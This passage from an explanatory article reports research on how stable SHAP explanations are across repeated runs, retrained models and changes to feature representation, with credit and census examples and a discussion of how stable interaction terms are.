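Boetius and colleagues also used their exact values to test estimators on neural networks. LeverageSHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the accuracy of an estimator that relies on boosted trees varied widely across datasets, so ProxySHAP's results on large tree models may not carry over to large networks.

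### How far repeated explanations differ

Even an exact calculation holds only for one model and one set of reference rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how much explanations change when either one changes, using four datasets and five types of model. The researchers kept the model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times for each case, drawing 100 reference rows at random each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. In a separate test, they kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model five times.

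These are the results for one type of neural network when only the explanation was rerun:

| Dataset | People | Features | Top three features differ | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% of pairs | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94 per cent chance of being a bad risk. In one of five runs, the main reasons were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. A lender that had to state its principal reasons could have sent either list. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

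The scores changed little, but many features had nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to change their order. Explanations of confident predictions also varied, and on Give Me Some Credit they sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

The study didn't separate the effects of sampling coalitions and sampling reference rows, but its settings allow a rough division. KernelSHAP covered every coalition for datasets with ten or fewer features, such as Give Me Some Credit, so the 49 per cent there must come from sampling reference rows. Raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the figure to 19 per cent. On German Credit, each run used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Even with the whole training set as reference data, the top three features differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for neural networks, probably because coalitions were sampled.

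On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explanations did, while on the two large ones it generally changed them less. A change after retraining is not necessarily an error, since the retrained model may use the features differently.

Stability can also be misleading. Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres made repeated explanations almost identical. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features found using cluster centres differed from those found using the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random rows.

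### Changing how a feature is written

SHAP explanations also change when a developer changes how the inputs are represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into ranges in census data from Virginia, retrained a boosted-tree model and compared the SHAP rankings. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places. This was possible with only eight features because the model used a separate column for each category. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

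In another test, the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the inputs to the explanation. Replacing one person's exact age with the median of one of 12 age ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance. An algorithm that searched for ranges that would make age seem less important could lower its rank further on average, while the scores still added up to the original decision for at least 88 per cent of people. In data on public health insurance, merging White and Black into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

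Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could hide discrimination from an auditor by changing how inputs are represented, such as by replacing exact ages with ranges. Unlike drawing a new random sample, this changes what SHAP explains. A model that receives only age ranges can't respond to age differences within a range, so a lower score for age may be correct for the rewritten inputs and still mislead an auditor about the model in use.

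Interaction terms can be manipulated in the same way. If a bank treats job and guarantor as one feature in Case A, the two single terms and the joint term of −0.25 become one term of 0.25, and the explanation no longer shows that either qualification could replace the other.

### Do interaction terms make explanations less stable?

When software samples coalitions, interaction terms are less stable than single scores. Thies and colleagues prove that the noise in SHAP-IQ's estimator grows with the size of the interaction, and in their benchmark, the estimator's correction does more harm for triples than for pairs. There are also more terms to estimate from the same sample. This instability disappears when the software can calculate the terms exactly, as it can for tree models or when there are only a few features.

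There is less evidence about the effect of reference rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* covers only one score per feature, so its percentages can't be applied to interactions. In Case A, the SHAP values and the joint term both depend on the share of reference rows with neither a job nor a guarantor. If that share is 30 per cent in a sample instead of 25, each SHAP value rises from 0.125 to 0.15 and the joint term goes from −0.25 to −0.30. Both grow by a fifth in magnitude, so here the interaction is as stable as the SHAP values relative to its size. A ranking of 190 pairs could still change more often than a ranking of 20 features if many pairs have nearly equal terms.

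The effect of retraining on interactions is also uncertain. The study's design would suit this question well. Researchers could calculate exact pairwise interaction terms for tree models, change only the reference rows or only the training seed, and count how often the leading pair changes or its term switches sign. A change of sign would matter most to an applicant, because it could change the explanation from "either qualification is enough" to "you need both".
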